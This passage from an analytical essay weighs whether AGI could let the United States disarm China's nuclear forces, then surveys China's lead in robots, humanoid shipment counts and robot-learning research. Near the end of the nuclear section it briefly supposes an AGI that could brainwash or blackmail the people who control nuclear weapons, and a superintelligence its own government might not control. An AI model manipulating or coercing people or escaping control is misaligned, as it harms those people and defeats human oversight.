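An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of destroying each one. Even then, it would face a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

The attacker could do better by attacking each launcher twice. If the two attempts were independent, the chance of missing a launcher would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the chance that none survived would rise to 78 per cent. But both attempts may well fail for the same reason. If the attacker's AI has mistaken a dummy for the real launcher, the second warhead will hit the dummy too.

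Nuclear strategists disagree about how much five surviving weapons matter. Most academics think a strike that leaves even a tenth of the enemy's weapons is pointless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20, and that a country able to limit its losses makes more believable threats. If that is right, AGI could help the United States without disarming China completely, by letting Washington bid higher in Fearon's auction. That might be enough to win a dispute over something China's leaders could live without, but probably not one over the survival of their government.

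### Missile defence

The attacker might also shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike, so a defence that a full Chinese attack would overwhelm could still be valuable. If five missiles survive with one warhead each, a defence with an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would stop all five about a third of the time. With a 95 per cent chance per warhead, it would stop all five 77 per cent of the time. But some Chinese missiles may carry three warheads, and if all five did, the 95 per cent defence would stop all 15 warheads only 46 per cent of the time.

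The defence has less than half an hour to detect the launches and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict their paths better, help design lighter interceptors and look for small differences between warheads and decoys. But a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space, where there is no air to slow the decoy, and China has good reason to hide what its decoys look like. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

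Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they are meant to stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a defender who tries to keep up loses, but the defender would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. The defender would still need several interceptors for each missile, because interceptors in low orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth.

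A rival could also avoid the defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and suggests a government could do the same with small nuclear bombs. He seems to doubt that AGI would detect every such attempt.

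### Attacks on command and control

The calculation with 100 launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently of the others. A successful attack on China's command system would make that assumption false, because it might prevent all of the launchers from receiving an order to fire.

Suppose that a cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of blocking the orders to all the launchers that survive the strike. The average number able to fire falls from 5 to 2.5, but the chance that none fires rises from 0.6 per cent to just over 50 per cent. No realistic improvement in finding trucks would help the attacker as much, and a cyberattack doesn't need a fleet of new satellites. China may be especially vulnerable because it stores warheads away from their launchers, so orders have to get through to bring them together before anyone can fire.

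Nuclear command systems are well defended. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and the American command system has more than 150 component systems, so an attacker would have to disable many at once. Governments can disconnect the most important parts from outside networks, use printed codes, and use AI to find and repair weaknesses. An attacker would also need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and couldn't test its malware on the real system because a test might look like the start of a war.

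Blocking the orders would only work temporarily, because the weapons would still exist and engineers might restore communications. Some countries have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were killed. China could adopt something similar, though letting officers or machines launch without new orders would make an accidental war more likely.

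### Why better software might not be enough

To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to stop the missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos within the same few minutes, which would take a great many machines. Pimpale's plan includes dense satellite constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks AI could make them affordable without robots, because so much of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work that AI could do.

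His own figures suggest this is optimistic. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over very few units. Those savings depend on making the devices in large numbers, which takes factories.

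Building these systems would probably take years, and the current American lead is six to eight months. China would see the satellites going up and could respond with more missiles, decoys and drones, which it is well placed to manufacture. An American lead in software would help less if China could build countermeasures faster than America could build sensors.

Better analysis of existing intelligence is the main exception. Winter-Levy notes that if AI suddenly made sense of data the United States already collects, China might not know that its trucks had become easier to find, so for a while it would have no reason to change anything. The United States would still have to deal with the submarines, but better analysis is the most likely way a software breakthrough could quickly create a dangerous opportunity.

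### Could a leader trust the plan?

The people who expect deterrence to fail are mostly thinking of systems well beyond AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, according to Rendall and colleagues. So do Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival's progress towards superintelligence to create opportunities for a disarming strike.

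Fearon answers that nobody could know whether the strike would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly the first time, and a simulation would be only as good as its assumptions. An AGI could tell the president that the plan had a 99 per cent chance of success, but nobody could check the number. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally impossible, however good the AI. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective, which would help the side that is hiding.

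The testing problem is serious, but a government could test more of the plan than Fearon implies. A navy could follow Chinese submarines for a year and record how often it lost them, and an army could fire interceptors at dummy warheads surrounded by decoys. Only the complete attack would be impossible to rehearse. Those tests might persuade a leader who already expected a war, but they would also give China time to notice and adapt.

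Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree with Aschenbrenner. They think deterrence survives as long as the threatened country can adapt about as fast as AI improves, but they say a jump to superintelligence within weeks or months could change their conclusion. Even then, they expect politics to slow any attempt to disarm China, because a president would have to order the launch of hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, trusting that an AI had found all of China's.

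Rendall and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how a superintelligence would affect international relations. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's claim that it "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", and compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Fearon argues that if we assume superintelligence can do anything, we can say nothing useful about policy, so he asks what it couldn't do. His example is a general who picks a route by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict. But a new kind of sensor might still find the general's army once it moves. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

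So we can't rule out that a superintelligence could disarm China. But that isn't a reason to expect it to do so within a few months of AGI, and it would still need machines to carry out its plan. The gorilla comparison also applies to the government that owns the superintelligence. If its officials couldn't understand the plan, they would have to risk their own cities by trusting a system they couldn't check and might not control.

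## What China's lead in robots consists of

An AI meant to win a war or outgrow a rival would need machines, and China makes and uses more of them than any other country. But "China leads in robots" can mean several things, and counting the robots each country sells doesn't show who makes the parts, who writes the software or who gets useful work out of the machines. For example, an American company might use Chinese motors and Japanese gears to assemble a humanoid robot for a car factory in Texas, and write the model that controls it. The robot might also carry boxes more slowly than the person it replaced.

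### Motors, magnets and gears

A robot's joint usually contains an electric motor, a gear that trades the motor's speed for force, and a sensor that measures the joint's position. The strongest compact motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. Chinese factories also make motors, batteries and cameras in huge numbers for electric cars, phones and drones, so a Chinese robot company can buy most of what it needs from existing suppliers. Luong uses the USCC's phrase "interlocking innovation flywheels" to describe how these neighbouring industries help each other.

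Unitree, the best-known Chinese humanoid maker, develops its own motors, gears and laser sensors, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. It launched its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at about $16,000. For Tesla's larger Optimus, Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. These figures are rough because Optimus isn't yet in mass production, and the gap would shrink if suppliers elsewhere had enough orders to produce in bulk.

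China is weaker in precision gears, where the Japanese companies Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco have long dominated, although cheaper Chinese gears are gaining market share. Some versions of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot also rely on a chip from the American company Nvidia.

### Industrial robots, installed and made

Most working robots are industrial robots, typically arms that weld, paint or move parts. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total. It had just over two million in operation, twice as many as three years earlier. These figures come from *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body.

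The lead grew in 2025. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts Chinese installations at 354,000, up 20 per cent, and China's share of the world total at 59 per cent. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12 per cent, and overtook Japan for second place.

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, but it also has about eight times as many manufacturing workers, roughly 100 million against fewer than 13 million. China added about 3.5 robots per thousand of these workers and the United States about 3, so American factories are automating at nearly the same pace. The total still matters more in a contest between states, because it better indicates how much each country could produce in a war.

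Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, or 55 per cent. That is about a third of world installations, not counting exports. Foreign companies supplied the rest, some of them from their own factories in China. The Swiss company ABB and Japan's Fanuc both build robots in Shanghai.

Chinese makers' share of their home market rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, according to IFR's *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*. In the metal and machinery industry, their share had reached 85 per cent. Their overall share fell slightly in 2025, when foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27 per cent and Chinese suppliers' by 15 per cent, according to IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). One year is weak evidence of a reversal, but it suggests that Chinese factories still want foreign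 robots when they expand quickly.

The United States is weaker as a maker of robots, because no American company is among the largest producers of industrial robot arms. The Chinese companies' main competitors are Japanese and European.

### Counting humanoids

China's lead is larger in humanoids, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. Three counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000, and the highest covers Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The table lists these counts and two for 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 count from the consultancy Omdia, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports the one from Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge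 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports the 2026 figures from Counterpoint, another research firm.

| Who counted | Period | World total | AgiBot (China) | Unitree (China) | American makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | About 13,000 | Over 5,100 | 4,200 | Tesla, Figure and Agility, 150 to 500 each |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 | 31% | 27% | Tesla, almost 5% |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | Under 3%, with all other non-Chinese makers |
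| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 | None in the top five |
| Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | Not given | Not given | Not counted |

The counts differ partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that Unitree objects to counting some of AgiBot's robots, which have a human-like torso on wheels. Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in total, and implies that it would still rank first if only those were counted. The distinction probably wouldn't matter to a factory manager, since wheels work well on a flat floor.

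Tesla's numbers are particularly uncertain. Counterpoint gives Tesla almost 5 per cent of its total for 2025, which would be nearly 800 robots, well above Omdia's limit of 500. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of what either AgiBot or Unitree shipped that year, so no plausible correction would put an American company in the lead.

China leads the US in robot shipments, but the two countries are much closer when judged by their products. Omdia put five companies in its top tier for product competitiveness, and two of them, Tesla and Figure, are American.

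### What the humanoids do all day

Most humanoids don't yet do factory work. In the first half of 2026, 33.6 per cent went to entertainment and performances, and 27 per cent to research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web. Another 19 per cent went to guiding visitors or customers, 12.8 per cent to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics.

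Smart Analytics Global reports that more than 70 per cent of shipments go to "industrial and commercial" uses. It and Counterpoint may be describing much the same market with seemingly different figures, since Counterpoint's named uses other than research and data add up to 70.3 per cent. Commercial customers include companies that rent out dancing robots, so the Smart Analytics Global figure is poor evidence that humanoids have become industrial workers.

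Applying Counterpoint's shares to 22,000 robots gives fewer than 4,000 humanoids sent to factories and warehouses worldwide in six months. At its 2025 pace, China installs about 45 ordinary industrial robots for every humanoid that goes to a factory or warehouse anywhere in the world.

Chinese robots do some real factory work. AgiBot's robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and in March 2026 a wheeled robot from the Chinese company Galbot passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). UBTech, another Chinese maker, raised its forecast for 2026 shipments of its factory model to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000.

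Forecasters have been too optimistic before, though. According to Mreža, Counterpoint earlier predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics together had reached less than 18 per cent by mid-2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year. Counterpoint now makes a more believable forecast, that industry and services will overtake entertainment and research over the next five years.

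Reliability is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose a robot needs 20 movements to pick up, turn and fit a part, and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It would complete the job only 82 per cent of the time. In a shift of 500 jobs, it would fail about 90 times, and someone would have to sort out each failure. At 99.9 per cent per movement, it would still fail about ten times. A demonstration can hide this problem, because the company can choose the task, arrange the objects and film the robot again if it drops something.

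People in the industry admit that much remains to be done. Luo Jianlan, AgiBot's chief scientist, described 2026 as a turning point when robots would go from handling many tasks "with limited proficiency" to doing them well enough for practical use. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, thinks robotics is approaching its "ChatGPT moment" but that getting there depends on breakthroughs in software (Zhou 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). CSET's *Physical AI* argues that the mature software, hardware and data that robots need to move around a changing environment do not yet exist at scale.

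### Drones

Chinese companies have been more successful at turning their manufacturing advantage into useful machines with drones than with humanoids. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's civilian drones, and estimates of its share are usually around 70 per cent or higher. Farmers, surveyors, film crews and police forces use them every day. A drone is much easier to control than a humanoid because it mostly flies through empty air and doesn't have to handle anything.

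The war in Ukraine has shown that small drones, including ones that soldiers build from cheap parts, matter in combat. Ukraine assembles millions of them a year but has relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. In wartime, a country can learn to assemble drones far faster than it can build an industry to make the parts.

China's lead in civilian quadcopters gives it an advantage in the cheap drones that armies lose by the thousand, since it could convert civilian production lines to make them. That lead doesn't automatically extend to large military drones, which have expensive sensors and secure communications. The United States is stronger in those.

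### Who writes the software that controls robots

American companies are much more competitive in software. Driverless cars are the best example, since they are robots that already do paid work in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, passed 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. The Chinese company Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week about six months later. By February 2026, Waymo had passed 400,000 a week.

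The ride counts rule out the claim that China leads in every kind of AI for machines that move. They don't show that American driving software is six months better, because ride counts also depend on regulators and prices, and these two companies are only part of a larger industry. A single robotaxi can also combine technology from both countries. Waymo builds its newest one on a vehicle from the Chinese brand Zeekr and adds its own sensors and computers in Arizona.

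For other robots, the most promising software is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the American start-up Physical Intelligence developed some of the most influential early ones. Chinese companies also train their own, and Galbot has designed one for factories. These models are hard to rank because their success depends on the robot's hands, the objects it handles and even the lighting, and because companies mostly report their own tests. American researchers are strong in this field, but the evidence that they lead is weaker than it is for language models.

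### RAND's count of AI companies

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published in August 2026, compared the two countries more systematically by looking at what their AI companies build rather than at a few famous laboratories and government plans. Its main finding was that 61 per cent of the American companies and 26 per cent of the Chinese ones offered only software.

According to 虎嗅网's *美智库* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation, the researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from employment records, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept only profit-making companies with clear evidence of developing AI themselves, which left 743 in the United States and 438 in China. In January and February 2026, AI search agents, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked up each company's products and methods.

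HK01's *美國蘭德智庫細查逾1000家中美AI公司 發現中美AI的「真正差異」* breaks companies down by type of machine. Because the American sample is much larger, the table adds a rough number of companies for each percentage.

| What the company builds | US share | US companies | Chinese share | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | About 450 | 26% | About 110 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | About 15 | 12% | About 50 |
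| Ground and four-legged robots | 16% | About 120 | 24% | About 105 |
| Autonomous driving | 7% | About 50 | 14% | About 60 |
| Products for manufacturing | 15% | About 110 | 30% | About 130 |

A Chinese AI company is far more likely than an American one to work on machines, but the United States has about as many companies doing so, except in humanoids. The American percentage is lower because the United States also has a great many software companies. The sample ignores company size, so Waymo counts the same as a small start-up, and we can't tell from it which country makes more robots or better ones.

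The American and Chinese companies use very similar software. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, were the most common design in both countries, used by 28 per cent of American companies and 27 per cent of Chinese ones. In each country, 19 per cent of companies used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. But American companies mainly used it to make language models give answers that people prefer, while Chinese companies mainly used it to control robots, vehicles and production lines.

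The study has several limitations. The researchers checked the AI agents' work by hand for only 25 companies. They dropped the categories with poor agreement, and agreement on the rest was above 90 per cent, but with so few companies, even 23 matches out of 25 would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75 per cent. The agents also relied mainly on English-language sources. They couldn't establish what design 68 per cent of the Chinese companies and 56 per cent of the American ones used, so the two countries' similar use of transformers could be partly an effect of which companies publish. The sample also leaves out universities and government laboratories.

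Random mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 61 to 26. Bias could explain some of it, because a Chinese company that writes software for local banks is harder to find in English than one that exhibits humanoids. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but there is no good reason to think it is reversed.

### What Chinese policy contributed

The Chinese government has supported robots for more than a decade and is now trying to combine them with AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. According to IFR, planners expect humanoids to become commercial products only towards the end of the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, and expect AI to take five to ten years to spread through ordinary industrial robots. Some companies selling humanoids appear to expect faster progress.

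The government also provides money. Chan described a $138 billion venture fund to Congress, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) mentions an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, along with laboratories and pilot zones that local governments pay for. *Full Stack* predicts that this support will help Chinese companies, but it considers some of it wasteful and credits private companies with most of the growth.

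Robot-training centres are a more unusual policy. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable supply of recorded robot movements, so someone has to produce it. A photograph in *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) shows staff at a centre in Zigong, Sichuan province, training humanoids to carry objects. In such centres, a worker typically guides a robot through the same task repeatedly while the robot records data from its cameras and joints. Leju, the fifth-largest humanoid maker, has robots in several of these centres, according to 杨.

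These training centres also buy robots, which makes the shipment figures harder to interpret. A local government that opens one creates demand for humanoids before any factory wants them. The investment will be sensible if the recordings lead to better robots. If they don't, robot makers could lose many customers at once.

In November 2025, China's planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, many of them selling very similar products, and that it needed to prevent a bubble. However, overcapacity doesn't necessarily end a country's lead. Many Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars failed during price wars, but the survivors learned to produce very cheaply. Unitree is already profitable and has listed its shares in Shanghai, which suggests that at least one humanoid maker could survive a crash.

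Policy explains only part of China's emphasis on machines. HK01 points out that Chinese plans also promoted brain-inspired computer designs and alternatives to transformers, but RAND found no sign that Chinese companies had adopted them more than American companies had. A simpler explanation is that companies apply AI where they have customers. American hospitals pay a great deal for an hour of a doctor's time, while China has an enormous number of production lines and a shrinking workforce. More than half of the Chinese companies in RAND's sample belonged to larger, diversified groups, which can test robots in their own factories. If this explanation is right, China's emphasis on machines would probably outlast a cut in subsidies, and American subsidies alone wouldn't create the same emphasis in the US.

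### American attempts to rebuild production

The US government has started to treat robots and drones as a matter of national security. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for work on the supply-chain problems of American robot and drone makers. That month the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, to expand magnet production. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery.

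American factories import most of their industrial robots, largely from Japanese and European brands, so a broad tariff on robots would make it more expensive to automate a factory in the United States. A tariff on Chinese humanoids alone would do less damage, because few American factories depend on them, but it would do little to make American parts cheaper.

The US government has gone further with drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones, and the Pentagon plans to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by 2027. Orders of that size give American suppliers a reason to build factories for motors and batteries, which a ban alone might not. Humanoid makers have no comparable customer. Tesla planned to start mass production of a new Optimus robot in 2026 and could use the robots in its own car factories,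 but it would still need suppliers for the motors, gears and magnets.

### How much of the claim is established

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with a group of advanced economies, the "G7+", in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group. They judge China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and applications. China's lead over the United States in making industrial robots is overwhelming, but its lead over the United States, Japan and Germany combined is much smaller, because Japan and Germany make many of the best industrial arms and precision gears.

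China installs the most industrial robots, ships the most humanoids, makes the most civilian drones, and has the cheapest supply of most of their parts. The evidence doesn't show that China leads in the software that controls robots, and the United States is at least level with China in driverless cars. No country has shown that it can get much useful factory work out of humanoids.

China's lead in robots does not depend on humanoids, although the humanoid figures get the most attention. If the humanoid market collapsed next year, China would still have more than two million industrial robots at work and make most of the world's magnets and small drones. An AI that could reliably control cheap machines could make that industrial base far more valuable, whichever country had developed the AI.

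## Whether one country's lead would spread to the other's field

Each country could use its lead to catch up in the other's field. The United States could use AGI to design robots and build the factories it lacks, and China could use its robots to collect data that would improve its AI models. If either approach worked quickly enough, one country would lead in both fields.

### How AGI could build up an industry

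An AGI could redesign a robot's joints to need fewer precision gears, and test thousands of versions in simulation before anyone built one. It could run a factory by ordering parts, scheduling the machines and working out why one had stopped. It could also use a camera and an earpiece to guide someone who had never assembled a gearbox through the job, watching each step and correcting mistakes. The United States would rely heavily on AI-guided workers at first, because it has many more workers than robots.

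In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe how this could develop in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that such an industry could double about once a year with today's physical technology. Finally, AI develops extremely small machines that can copy themselves in weeks or days. This last estimate is much more speculative than the others because it relies on how production improves with experience and how fast small organisms reproduce.

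The doubling time is how long a set of robots and factories takes to build another set like itself, including the mines and power stations it depends on. If American robots could make every part of a robot except the gears, and the supply of gears grew by 20 per cent a year, robot production would soon grow by only 20 per cent a year.

Even the first stage could disprove the forecast that the US will lead in AI software and China in robots. By value, China's factories produce less than twice as much as American ones, so if American output rose tenfold over three years while China's stayed flat, it would overtake China's within the first year. But output by value understates China's advantage in motors, magnets and other things that robots need, and China has about eight times as many manufacturing workers for an AI to direct.

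Physical limits would eventually stop this growth. Sunlight brings roughly 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people now use, so an economy whose energy use grew with its output could double only about 12 times before it needed all that sunlight. Waste heat and shortages of land and minerals would slow growth long before then. But a contest between two countries could be over after three or four doublings, so these limits might come too late to protect China's lead.

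Past emergencies give some idea of how fast factories can expand. During the Second World War, annual American production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year for fighter planes and almost 4.5 a year for tanks (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). So very fast growth is possible even with human managers. But the country already had car factories it could convert, whereas building a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing took four years.

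If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 5 to 10 million. The world made about 16,000 in 2025. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build robots, so an AGI might expand production faster.

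### Whether American robots could catch up

Suppose China starts with ten times as many useful robots as the United States and doubles them every year. That is much faster than its recent pace, since its stock of industrial robots took three years to double. To catch up, the United States needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings than China. If AGI lets the United States double its robots every six months, it gains one doubling a year on China and catches up in about 3.3 years. If its robots double every nine months, it gains a third of a doubling a year and needs about ten years.

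The ten-year version probably couldn't happen, because China's industrial robots would multiply a thousandfold, from two million to two billion. Shortages of materials or electricity would probably slow both countries before then, perhaps while China was still ahead.

Even 3.3 years is a long time for China to go without similar AI, since its models are only six to eight months behind. The table shows how close the United States would get if, after eight months, China's robots began to double as fast as American ones and the ratio in the last column stayed the same from then on.

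| American doubling time | Time to catch up if China never gets similar AI | Chinese robots per American robot after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 10 years | 8.6 |
| Six months | 3.3 years | 6.3 |
| Three months | 13 months | 2.5 |
| Two months | 8 months | 1.0 |
| One month | 3.6 months | 0.06 |

If the United States doubled its robots every six months, it would still have less than a sixth as many as China when the US monopoly ended. To catch up within the eight months, it would have to double them every two months, six times as fast as Hadshar and Davidson expect from the first fully automated industry.

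American growth would also take time to speed up. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes two years or more to build in most Western countries, although a company can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Chinese companies usually build a factory in 10 to 12 months and have sometimes done it in six to nine. If the US spent eight months converting car plants, China might have similar AI before those plants produced their first robot.

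An AGI might also help the United States by designing a robot that does the work of three Chinese ones, and Japan and Germany could add their robots to the American side. If that cut China's starting advantage from 10:1 to 2:1, a six-month doubling time would close the gap in one year instead of 3.3. But new software can also improve old robots, so if China stole or matched the American AI, it could install it on many more machines.

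The result in this example therefore depends more on how long only the United States has the better AI than on how many robots China starts with. At a six-month doubling time, halving China's starting advantage would let the United States catch up one year sooner, but the United States would not catch up if China got similar AI in the first year.

### The argument that machines improve the models

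*Two Loops*, Luong's research paper for the USCC, describes two processes that she expects to reinforce each other. In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish open-weight models, developers adapt them, and the companies build on the improvements. In the physical loop, factories and robot makers use AI, the machines record what happens, and the recordings are used to train better models that can do harder jobs.

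Small models connect the loops. A model that inspects parts on a production line doesn't need advanced mathematical ability, so a company can adapt a small open-weight model in days and run it on modest hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much to use as frontier models. Since adapting and running small models takes few advanced chips, American export controls do little to slow the physical loop.

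Her evidence that the physical loop works is thin. She describes a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras helped AI inspect products, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year. AI was evidently useful to the factory, but this example doesn't show that the factory's data produced a better model or that the model would work in another factory.

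For the loop to help China as a whole, companies would also have to share their data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". China lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which encourages them to collect it but may make them less willing to give it away. The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published some of their training data, but American companies can use it too.

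### What robots learn from working

Experiments with groups of robots provide better evidence that the loop can work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots practise the same task. When a robot fails, the system searches other robots' successful attempts for moments that resemble the one just before the failure. It then trains the shared model more heavily on what the successful robots did next. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, or about two failures in 120 trials instead of 25. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

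Larger groups of robots generally learned more, which supports Luong. But a company can benefit from far fewer robots than a whole country has. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AgiBot and its partners that used only 16 two-armed robots. One model reached an average success rate of 95 per cent on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea, typically after a few hours of practice. At the price of a Unitree G1, even 96 robots would cost about $1.5 million, which any serious American robot company could afford.

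Having many robots should matter more for learning many different tasks, though extra data brings diminishing returns. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) measured how pretraining on more demonstrations improved a robot model called GO-1. Its average score was 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. Ten times as much data removed only about a fifth of the shortfall from a perfect score. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take about a thousand times as much data.

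Precise work may need even more data. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with 1/(P − c), where P is the error the task allows and c is a limit set by the robot system. If c is 1 millimetre and going from a tolerance of 3 millimetres to 2 takes ten times as much data, going from 2 millimetres to 1.5 would take another hundred times as much. Near the limit, a company would do better to improve the robot than to collect more data, and China's nearby parts suppliers would help with that.

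Repetition also teaches a robot less than variety does. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) reports an experiment on clearing rubbish in which doubling the number of demonstrations made a noticeable difference when the robot trained with four objects, but almost none when it trained with 16. A million robots making the same weld would produce a lot of data but little new information. China's advantage comes from its many kinds of factories and would shrink if companies did not share their data.

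### Whether video and simulation can replace factory data

American companies are trying to teach robots without first putting large numbers of them to work. The start-up Generalist pays for recordings of people doing ordinary tasks with sensors on their hands. In *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, the company says it trained its basic model on half a million hours of these recordings and no robot data. It then needed only about one hour of robot data to teach the model each new task, and success rates reached 99 per cent on several, including folding boxes and packing phones. These results come from the company's own tests, and it admits that other tasks didn't reach that level.

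Generalist has collected this data quickly. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a total of 270,000 hours only five months earlier, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. The company also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Nvidia and two American universities, reports similar results from video filmed by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Robots' average score for task completion rose from 0.30 when the model trained on 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, and was still rising at that point. The tasks included separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The researchers also needed some robot data, including up to 100 demonstrations for each task, but collecting it did not require a national robot industry. They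 ran some of the tests on a Unitree G1, so an American model can benefit from cheap Chinese robots as long as American laboratories can buy them.

If human recordings are enough, the number of robots a country has matters less for training its models. But China might still keep its advantage, because it has far more factory workers who could wear the cameras. Beijing could also pay for recordings on a large scale, as it already pays for robot-training centres.

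Simulation would favour the United States more clearly, because it turns computing power into practice for robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that a model trained only in simulation controlled real robots. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), models trained on simulated demonstrations did about as well as those trained on real ones, although each set contained only 100 demonstrations.

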